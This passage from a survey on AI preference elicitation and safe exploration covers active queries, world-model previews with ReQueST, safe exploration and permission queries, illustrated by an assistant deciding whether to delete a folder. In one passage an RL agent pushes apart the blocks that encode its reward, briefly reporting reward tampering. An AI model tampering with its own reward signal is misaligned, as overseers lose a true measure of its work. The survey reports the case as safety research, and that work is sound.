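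Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the value that the agent expects. When the assistant asked twenty questions about files under a court order, its expected score for archiving rose from 8 to nearly 10 as it grew more certain of a false hypothesis. A wrong prior also distorts the agent's estimate, before it asks, of a question's value. With the probability of D at 0.98, the assistant would delete without asking, and would put the value of a fully revealing question at 2.2 instead of 4.4.

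### Learning from comparisons

When there are too many possible reward functions to list, researchers usually describe a behaviour by a few features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The AI then learns what the overseer wants by learning the weights. For a clean-up, the features might be the disk space freed, the number of files lost and the number of links broken.

Active preference learning does this in a loop. The AI begins with a belief about the weights, often represented by a few hundred samples. It shows the overseer two behaviours and records which one they choose. Using a model of how people choose, such as the Boltzmann model, it raises the probability of weights that would have made this choice likely. It then searches for the pair it expects to learn the most from under the new belief, and shows that pair next. Planning the whole sequence of questions in advance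 is generally intractable, so most methods choose only the best next pair at each step.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied the loop to autonomous driving. The system generated its own pairs of trajectories (complete sequences of movements) in traffic with other cars. It learned the reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories. After the simulations, the researchers ran a user study.

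To choose a pair, Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. When an answer y arrives, the first step of Bayes' rule reduces the total weight of the hypotheses from 1 to P(y), before rescaling. This fall is the volume removed. Averaged over the answers, it is:

expected volume removed = 1 − sum over y of P(y)²

With two options, the volume removed is at most one half, which it reaches whenever the AI considers both answers equally likely. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) noticed that two identical trajectories also reach this maximum. People can only pick between them at random, so every hypothesis loses half its weight. The hypotheses' relative weights don't change, so the AI learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because search algorithms tend to get stuck before finding this question.

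Pairs that are nearly identical cause the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second seem equally likely. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

For example, suppose everyone has a favourite speed, loses one point of reward for each metre per second away from it, and chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The questions "4.9 or 5.1?" and "2.5 or 7.5?" then both score one half under volume removal, but the information gain is about 0.007 bits for the first and 0.74 bits for the second.

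Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about their answer from the AI's uncertainty about it. When the options are identical, both are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues show that the computing required is no higher in order of magnitude than for volume removal.

Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four simulated tasks, each tested with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Adding an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers and helped volume removal in particular, but information gain was still faster.

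They then tested both methods with 15 people in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour produced by the rewards learned from these questions. The samples are small, but the theoretical argument against volume removal doesn't depend on them.

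Choosing one question at a time is less risky with information gain than with value of information. If slips are independent, each new answer tends to add less information than it would have added earlier. Bıyık and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to prove that the one-at-a-time method gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it may ask about three times as many questions. Value of information lacks this property. In the earlier example, asking a question once was worth nothing, but asking it twice was worth 2.5. Bıyık and colleagues also use submodularity to justify a simple stopping rule. They set a minimum number of bits for each question and stop when no question is expected to provide more than its minimum. The drawback is that someone has to decide how many bits justify asking a question. It is easier to decide when to stop asking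 and act if the benefit of a question and the burden of asking it are both measured in units of reward.

### Asking about second-best options

People who design reward functions usually try one, watch what the AI does and correct the function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned this trial and error into a series of chosen questions.

In the paper's example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She wants low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She starts by penalising price alone, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she considers the job done. She forgot to penalise overnight flights, and nothing reminded her because the assistant never chose one during setup. The next time it shops, it buys a cheap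 overnight flight.

An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about the one they meant. It assumes only that the written function leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer tested. This makes the AI suitably unsure about new situations, but the AI can't learn how Alice feels about overnight flights, because it learns from her only that the $7 flight was best.

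The active version instead has Alice choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead the AI to buy the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2. With five candidate reward functions, learning which is best distinguishes at most five possibilities, while comparing them in pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is correct.

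Two complicated reward functions can be hard to compare, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which Alice adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the other weights stay fixed. The algorithm chooses which features she adjusts, and the values of the fixed weights, to maximise information gain. Alice could make the adjustment by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

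The experiments tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on finding a path through a small grid with hot and cold objects. The system asked 20 questions and then had to act in new situations. When each question offered a small set of options, even randomly chosen ones, the system did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for their information gain improved the results further.

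One of their results shows the danger of judging a method by bits alone. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the system assumed a simple weighted sum, its entropy became low while its performance in new situations stayed poor. It became certain of a wrong answer, as the assistant did with the court order. When the list of hypotheses included such combinations, the system could learn them from the same simple questions.

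All the answers came from simulated people whose errors followed exactly the model the system assumed, so the experiments don't show how well real designers would answer. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training situations. ReQueST, a later method, avoids this problem by generating imagined situations to ask about.

### Doing without a prior

Every method so far needs probabilities, and an AI may have no good basis for them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses only the set of reward functions that remain possible. An action's regret under one of these functions is how far it falls short of the best action. An AI that follows the minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret across the set is smallest.

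In the folder example, deleting everything has a maximum regret of 110, because it scores −100 under A, where the best option scores 10. Removing the duplicates and archiving tie at 8. The rule doesn't break the tie because it ignores probabilities, even though the assistant has good reason to think that A is three times as likely as P.

The rule can also rank questions. Asking "Should I remove only the duplicates?" limits regret to at most 6, whatever the answer, while asking "Will you need these files again?" limits it only to 7. An assistant using this rule would therefore prefer a question worth 0.8 to one worth 3.6, but an overconfident prior couldn't mislead it.

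Regan and Boutilier worked with larger problems, with many states, many possible actions in each, and an unknown reward for every combination of state and action. The AI knows a lower and an upper limit for each reward and asks whether a particular reward is above the midpoint between them. It picks a reward whose limits are far apart and that matters a great deal to either the policy it currently favours or the policy that could outperform that one by the most. The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that always asks about the reward whose limits are farthest apart.

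On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the first method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the gaps between the limits still added up to 67.8% of their original total. The simpler method learned far more about the rewards, reducing that total to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

The same pattern appeared when the AI had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards. A method that prepared for the lowest possible reward, rather than the largest regret, asked about 68% of the rewards and did worse.

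In the folder case, this suggests that the assistant can leave most of the overseer's preferences unexplored. It doesn't have to know how much they value disk space if no plausible figure would change its choice. However, Regan and Boutilier assumed that every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward. They left noisy answers to future work.

### Letting language models choose the question

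A language model can write the questions as well as the hypotheses. In BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, the model first produces its filtered list of candidates and then proposes a varied set of questions. For each question and each candidate, it estimates how likely each answer would be if that candidate were correct. A program puts these estimates into the second formula for information gain and asks the question with the highest score.

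The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 yes-or-no questions, for 100 targets of each kind.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| It judged which proposed question was most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program chose the most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
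| The program calculated the information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Averaged over six models and the three kinds of target, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than when the models wrote their questions directly. The second row is perhaps the most useful for anyone building an assistant. In that row, the model chose from the same proposed questions as the program but was much worse at picking the best one.

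People's tastes are harder to infer than the animal in a guessing game. Choudhury and colleagues also had models recommend films to 200 simulated users after asking each five multiple-choice questions. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that wrote its own questions, though the advantage was smaller than in the guessing game. A version that chose questions only by how unpredictable the answers were gave no improvement. Such a version can favour a question about ice cream because people's answers vary widely, even though those answers are unrelated to their taste in films.

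Grand and colleagues studied how models use information once they have it. In their version of Battleship, one player, the captain, has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. The captain can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then ran language models on the same boards. They scored the shots using F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

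When the weaker models chose their own questions, 18.5% of those from Llama-4-Scout, a small model, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o could not have yielded any new information. When a program picked the most informative of several questions that the model had proposed, these shares fell to 0.2% and 1.2%, and the information gained per question rose by up to 0.227 bits. Yet the models' F1 scores improved by only 0.021 to 0.026, so the better answers did little to improve their shots.

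Scores rose much more when the program also used the answers to choose the shots and to decide when to ask. Llama-4-Scout's score then rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. Both beat the human players in about 82% of simulated match-ups and GPT-5 playing without help in 67%. Llama-4-Scout did this at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The human players and GPT-5 had asked only about eight questions per game, while the weaker models had asked 14 or 15 on their own.

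GPT-5, which scored 0.716, gained little when a program chose its questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something equivalent internally. If so, explicit calculation may help the stronger models released since then less, at least in games like this one.

Battleship also differs from most real tasks in that a programmer can write down the rules for every legal board. The program samples boards that fit the answers so far and uses them to calculate how many bits a question would yield and where to shoot. When the unknown is what an overseer wants done with a folder, the samples have to come from the language model's own list of intents, so the calculation can be no better than that list.

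## Can the AI learn from imagined behaviour instead of real actions?

If the AI can show what a dangerous act would do, an overseer can judge the act before anyone carries it out. Deleting the folder to see how the overseer reacts has an expected score of −34. The assistant can learn just as much, without deleting any files, by showing a preview of the empty folder and asking "Is this what you want?"

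Even if the overseer approves, the preview may have left out something that would have made them refuse. Deleting is better than archiving only if the chance of this is below about 5%.

Ordinary software can predict most of the consequences of actions in a folder. A robot or a car usually has to learn a world model, which is a simulator that predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action.

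### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST for an AI that begins without knowing how its environment behaves, what earns reward or which states are unsafe. The method has five steps:

1. The AI gathers recordings of behaviour in the environment and trains a world model on them.
2. It uses the world model to compose trajectories that never took place.
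3. The overseer labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The AI retrains its reward model, a learned function that predicts the overseer's labels. It then returns to step 2, until the overseer is satisfied with the reward model's judgements.
5. Only then does the AI act for real. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward, replanning as it goes.

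Ideally, the AI would choose the trajectories with the highest value of information, but that would mean working out how every possible answer would change its later behaviour. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler aims and, in each round, generate one trajectory for each aim.

| Aim of the query | Why show it | A matching preview of the folder |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | The label is likely to change the reward model | Everything deleted, which scores 10 under D and −100 under A |
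| High predicted reward | The overseer can catch behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good | Everything archived, the assistant's current plan |
| Low predicted reward | The overseer can confirm what is unsafe, and the model gets examples that are rare in ordinary data | The current project's files deleted as well |
| Novelty | The labels cover more kinds of behaviour | The files moved to a colleague's drive |

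The AI measures uncertainty by training several neural networks from different random starting points and checking how much their predictions disagree. This can fail because separately trained networks often make the same mistake, as the bird classifiers did. Showing the overseer the behaviour with the highest predicted reward can still expose the mistake before an agent acts on it.

A search for useful trajectories can also produce nonsense, such as a folder with a negative number of files. ReQueST therefore picks the trajectory τ that maximises:

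J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves the chosen aim, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model, and λ sets the weight given to realism.

Suppose an ordinary preview of the archive has a J of 0.6 and a probability of 0.1. A second preview, in which deletion breaks another team's report, has a J of 0.9, but the world model gives it a probability of one in a million because broken links were very rare in its training data. With λ = 0, the assistant shows the broken report. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the archive totals 0.37 and the broken report −0.48, so the assistant shows the archive. The term that filters out nonsense can therefore also filter out a rare accident the overseer most needs to see.

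### What the first experiments tested

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that labelled behaviour according to a known reward function. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in a square while avoiding a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way.

ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baseline agents, which asked only about places they had visited, didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

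This result provides little evidence about learned simulators, though, because the researchers programmed the rules of movement by hand. They also set λ to zero, so a query could place the agent anywhere in the square, even somewhere it couldn't reach. They describe the task as a sanity check, designed so that unrestricted queries should succeed and realistic ones should not. The result shows the benefit of asking about places the agent hasn't been, but when the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

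A car-racing video game was a stronger test because the AI learned its world model from images. ReQueST again outperformed the baselines, but only realistic queries worked well. Even with a large λ, the trajectories were incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start each one from a real recorded state and constrain it further. In this game, leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road unless the AI sought out such cases.

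The recordings in the car game came from random driving. Gathering such recordings on a real road would be at least as dangerous as the learning they were supposed to replace. Reddy and colleagues reply that an AI can reuse one world model for many tasks, which spreads the burden of gathering recordings across them, and that recordings of careful experts or past accidents could be used instead of recordings of random behaviour.

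### From simulated users to people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with recordings and feedback from people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, the distance between two red blocks encoded the agent's reward signal, so touching the blocks interfered with the signal.

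Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena and trying to avoid its dangers. Their roughly 15,000 recordings were used to train the world model. The reward model required far less work, with one contractor per round watching imagined clips and drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. This took eight hours in the first round and two in the second. The first round's clips showed random actions, and the second round's showed behaviour with high or low predicted reward, so the study used only two of the four aims.

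In the version with the edge, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, which Rahtz and colleagues summarise as an order of magnitude. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened when contractors slipped while making recordings. The ReQueST agent was less capable. It ate two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three, though the standard agent learned from the true rewards.

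When the blocks were present, the standard agent learned to push them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it hardly did the task. Only ReQueST's agent could collect apples there, because a person had already marked going near the blocks as bad.

The researchers also repeated the training without any recordings that contained an accident, and the final agent was about as safe as before. This partly answers the objection about dangerous data, because people can mark an approach to the edge as unsafe without the AI ever seeing a fall. But this approach depends on the danger having visible warning signs. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its hand. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the world model generalises to porcelain ones.

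Apples in the simulator appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to give a clip the neutral score of zero if it was too blurred to follow, so a blurred accident would have counted as harmless. The researchers also couldn't reliably simulate whole episodes. They chose their reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in the real world.

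### Errors where the danger is

A world model is least reliable in situations that its recordings rarely cover, such as accidents, which careful people rarely record. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs without running them, notes that a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most. MLE-World's training data therefore includes failed runs. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator also fails most often in states that the agent reaches only after learning has changed its behaviour.

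Planning makes this worse, because an error that makes a bad plan look good also makes the agent more likely to choose it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it reverses the real environment's ranking of any two policies. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, avoiding such reversals is essentially impossible unless the simulator ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or treats them all as equal. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals beyond a chosen size become possible.

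People can help repair a simulator by judging which of its clips is more realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined agent walks round a wall and another passes straight through it. Someone asked which agent did the task better may choose the second because it is faster, which reinforces the simulator's error, but someone asked which clip is more realistic will reject it. RENEW collects these judgements of realism mainly for situations where several versions of the simulator disagree.

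In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of moves the simulator predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. The labels came from a program with access to the true rules, so this doesn't show how well people would do. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to build a simulator from nothing, since it took about a million of them to match the results from 1,000 observed moves.

An overseer looking at a preview of the folder has to answer the same two questions. They may well approve a preview that shows the old files gone and every report that uses them still working, even though that can't happen.

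### Letting the overseer drive

ReQueST is slow to find useful trajectories. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, report that ReQueST took more than three minutes to compose each 50-step clip on the car-racing game. A person had to wait about four hours in total for the clips behind its best result. In their method, DROPJ, the person drives the car inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. The AI then cuts these drives into clips and asks for comparisons.

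The clips from human driving were more varied, and the resulting agent appeared to drive better, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). The AI also asked whether each clip was safe, and it asked for a preference only if both were. It weighted choices made for safety more heavily than choices between two safe clips. With this method, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences that included an "equal" option, but it also covered less of the track.

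The clips were often hard to judge. Two people who labelled the same 600 pairs both skipped 172 of them, partly because the driving was ambiguous or the simulator had made things up. When both gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs without one. The method still worked when many answers about safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

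None of these experiments compared a person's label for an imagined clip with their reaction to the same event in real life. An overseer might shrug at a picture of an empty folder and be upset the next morning when they need one of the files. Even a clear and accurate simulator wouldn't remove this difference.

### Imagining outcomes without a simulator

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses no world model. Two language models first discuss a task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, and agree on a few measurable features and a plausible range for each. EARS then represents an imagined trajectory as a list of feature totals drawn at random from those ranges. Among pairs of trajectories that differ in at most two features, it looks for the pair whose comparison is most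 uncertain, and it learns from each answer how much weight to give the features.

For the folder, such a query might be "Would you rather free 6 GB and break two links, or free 4 GB and break none?" The assistant doesn't have to know whether either outcome is possible.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They scored each learned reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. On one of the insulin tasks, EARS scored 0.84 when a language model used a detailed description to answer its comparisons, while a language model that wrote a reward function directly from the same description scored 0.21. EARS did worse than the directly written reward function on one traffic task. When the answers came from the true reward function,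 EARS generally needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real trajectories.

The study had no human labellers, so it is unclear whether people can give sensible answers about outcomes that may be physically impossible. It also measured rankings and didn't train agents on the learned rewards. To use those rewards, an assistant would still have to predict how many links a real deletion would break. If the language models leave legal restrictions off the list of features, the comparisons can't show that a court order matters.

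### Previews and dry runs for software agents

Software agents have an advantage over robots because they can often copy what they are about to change. The assistant can duplicate the folder and run the deletion on the copy, or use a dry-run option, which lists what a command would do without doing it. Such a test can show exactly what would happen to the files, but it won't show what would happen to a report on another team's computer unless the copy includes that computer too.

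An agent can't usually copy someone else's website, so it has to predict how the site will respond. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase", generates the page it expects to see and revises its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. *SafePred* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, predicting short-term and long-term risks before each action. It improved safety in tests, but its failures showed that such a check depends on how well the model reasons and how good its safety policy is.

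Training can make these predictions more accurate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how software environments respond. In one task, the model predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before checking its routing settings, so the model changed the right setting. The share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. If errors are independent, five predictions in a row will all be correct only about 29% of the time at the higher rate, far below the roughly 95% that the assistant would need before relying on a preview to delete files.

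*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that predictions were still unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially further into the future. It also found that agents could keep their safety gains after the researchers altered the predictions. An agent may therefore become safer without properly using the simulator's predictions, so a better safety score doesn't prove that they are accurate.

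Most of these checks compare a predicted outcome with a safety policy that someone has already written. A policy against deleting shared files would stop the assistant, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether this overseer wants the folder deleted. To learn that, it has to show the overseer the prediction, including what it couldn't check. If it says, "This would delete 500 files, and I can't see whether other teams use them," the overseer has a reason to find out before approving.

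## Which real actions are safe enough to use as tests?

A preview can't show everything, so an assistant may sometimes want to take a small real step and see how the overseer reacts. But it has to judge whether the step is safe before it knows what the overseer counts as harm.

The usual way out is to judge the action under every hypothesis still in play:

1. For each possible test, the assistant works out what the action would cost if each hypothesis were right.
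2. It discards the test if the cost is unacceptable under any plausible hypothesis.
3. From the tests that remain, it picks the one with the highest value of information after subtracting the expected cost.

The assistant can judge whether an action is safe enough to use as a test without knowing which hypothesis is right, as long as it knows what each one implies. Someone still has to decide which harms are unacceptable and which hypotheses are plausible.

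In the folder example, suppose that any permanent loss of more than one point is unacceptable. Suppose also that the overseer has a 50% chance of noticing a change to a single file, and speaks up only if they object.

| Test action | If D is right | If A is right | If P is right | Verdict | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive one file | The file still needs deleting | A start on the job | Someone has to move the file back | Passes | 2.2 |
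| Remove one spare copy | A start on the job | No content lost | A start on the job | Passes | 0 |
| Delete one file that has no copy | A start on the job | Permanent loss | Permanent loss | Fails | 0 |

Deleting a single file could do nearly as much harm as deleting the whole folder, because a few files often hold most of the value and the assistant can't tell which. Under A, deleting the folder scores 110 points less than archiving it. If that loss were spread evenly over 500 files, deleting one would lose only 0.22 points, but the file the assistant deletes could account for nearly all 110. If the assistant archives the file instead, it can restore it, however valuable it turns out to be.

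A harmful test isn't necessarily informative, either. If the assistant deletes a file, archiving is still the best plan whether or not the overseer objects, because hearing nothing raises the probability of D only to 0.75. Removing a spare copy is harmless but equally useless, because the overseer would be content under D, A and P alike.

### How unlikely must a hypothesis be before the assistant ignores it?

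Whether deleting one file passes depends on how probable a hypothesis must be for the assistant to count it as plausible. With a cut-off of 5%, A and P both count, and the deletion fails. With a cut-off of 15%, P drops out, but the deletion still fails because of A. With a cut-off of 35%, only D is left, and the deletion passes.

New evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant asks "delete or archive?" and the overseer replies "delete". If the overseer has a 10% chance of slipping, that reply leaves A at 5.2% and P at 1.7%. A cut-off of 5% still blocks the deletion, but one of 6% allows it. An overconfident model that started with D at 98% would have A at only 1.5% before the assistant asked anything.

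How the assistant divides up its hypotheses also matters. If it splits A into ten versions, one for each place the archive could go, each might have a probability of 3%. With a 5% cut-off, the assistant would then ignore all ten, even though there is a 30% chance that one of them is right. A better method is to add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses under which an action is unacceptable, and compare the total with the cut-off. For deleting one file, the total is 40% however finely the assistant divides its hypotheses.

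A cut-off of zero would leave the assistant unable to do anything, because a court order could make it unacceptable to move even one file, and an audit at noon could make it unacceptable to wait. A sensible cut-off is lower when the possible loss is larger. For deleting the whole folder, the scores in the first table put it at about 5%. No cut-off protects against a hypothesis the assistant hasn't thought of, so researchers have looked for safeguards that rely less on the list of hypotheses.

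### Keeping a way back

One such safeguard is to take only steps that the AI can undo. Many algorithms for reinforcement learning assume that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. A robot helicopter that has crashed can't. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced this assumption with a requirement. Suppose that someone may recall the agent at an unpredictable moment. A policy is δ-safe if:

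P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The user chooses the safety level δ. The probability takes into account both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

The agent must have a single plan for getting home that is likely enough to work despite its uncertainty. Knowing that either the upper or the lower passage back is open isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which one.

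Moldovan and Abbeel also show why an agent can't simply sort individual actions into safe and unsafe ones. In one of their examples, the same first move begins both a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and another that is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in what the agent does next and how often. Similarly, the assistant can easily put one archived file back, but 500 one-file tests would archive the whole folder.

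Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first finds the best way home and estimates the chance of getting home from each state, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping this estimate high enough. The penalty makes the agent somewhat too cautious. In one grid of hills, where the agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, the algorithm treated a 20% risk of getting stuck as 40%.

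They also used height data from a spacecraft to simulate a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Fall in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
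| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned for the average terrain and ignored its own uncertainty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Some caution helped the rover learn, but the best result came at a safety level that tolerates a 30% chance of being stranded. No policy on this map could guarantee a safe return.

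This approach suits an AI that is unsure what people want, because the rover only has to know where home is and how it can move, not what makes a crater bad. However, returning to the starting point doesn't undo everything that happened on the way. For example, the assistant can archive a file and move it back an hour later, but in that hour a colleague may miss a deadline, or someone may read a confidential document if the archive is open to more people.

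### Growing outwards from a safe start

An AI can also begin with an action it knows to be safe and try slightly different ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed an algorithm called SafeOpt for this. It needs at least one safe option to start from, a threshold h below which a result counts as harmful, and a limit L on how quickly results can change from one option to a similar one. An untested option x′ joins the safe set if, for some option x that is already in it:

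lowest plausible result of x − L × distance between x and x′ ≥ h

Suppose the assistant archives files in batches and the overseer rates each batch out of 10, with anything below 3 counting as harm. A batch of one file is rated at least 7, after allowing for noise in the ratings. If each extra file can lower the rating by at most 0.5, the assistant can safely try batches of up to nine files, because 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3. If it tries nine and the rating is at least 6, the limit rises to fifteen.

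SafeOpt estimates the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested option from similar ones and gives a margin of error. It tests the option with the widest margin of error among those that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test stays above the threshold and the algorithm eventually finds an option close to the best one it can safely reach. SafeOpt won't find a better option that it could reach only by testing unsafe ones.

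Researchers tested SafeOpt on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while the fourth recommendation from an algorithm without a safety limit scored below it. They also used records of 351 electrical stimulations in rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, whereas the unrestricted algorithm soon chose harmful ones. Both tests used existing data, so they put no viewer or animal at risk.

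*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* comes closer to the three-step rule, because its method picks the most informative of the options that are safe with high probability. The method also estimates safety directly from the Gaussian process, so nobody has to choose L separately.

Sui and colleagues point out that their guarantees are stronger than Moldovan and Abbeel's because they study a simpler problem, in which one test doesn't change the situation for the next. They also assume that someone has fixed the threshold in advance and that the AI can measure the result. The AI could use an overseer's ratings as the measurement, but it gets each rating only after it has acted.

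The assumption of smoothness is harder to defend for the folder of documents than for a voltage or a walking speed. Nine files might earn a rating of 6, and including a tenth might lower it to 0 because that file is under a court order. The assistant could not have predicted this from the first nine.

### Asking permission to change things

If the AI can ask questions, it can learn that more actions are safe without trying anything risky. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent's surroundings as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone. If it is unsure about a feature, it leaves that feature alone until the user says it may change it.

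This default protects against some harms that the agent's hypotheses don't cover. An assistant following it would ask "May I move files out of this folder?" before archiving any, which would give the overseer a chance to mention the court order.

Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so the algorithm first finds the ones that could affect its plans. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a switch:

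1. The robot plans as if it may change everything it is unsure about. Its quickest route would dirty a carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again as if the carpet is off limits. The new route involves moving a box and opening a door, so these are relevant too.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of the relevant features off limits, until no plan changes anything new.

In the example, only the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, so the robot needn't ask about the other box and the other door. The algorithm also skips 11 of the 16 combinations because earlier plans already cover them.

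If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses them by minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier used to choose questions about rewards. For each possible set of questions, the robot calculates how much worse its plan could be, under the least favorable permissions, than if it had asked a different set. It then asks the set for which this shortfall is smallest. In 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method, which added one promising plan's features at a time, fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

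An overseer can also give permission with a condition, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes the door again by the end. With the simpler method, the robot used both of its questions to ask whether it could open the door and whether it could leave the door open. With the minimax-regret algorithm, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. An agent gains less by asking whether it can leave something changed when it can easily undo the change.

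A poor choice of questions makes the robot less efficient but not less safe, since it acts only on permissions it has received.

This first method assumes that the robot already has one safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no safe plan yet. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

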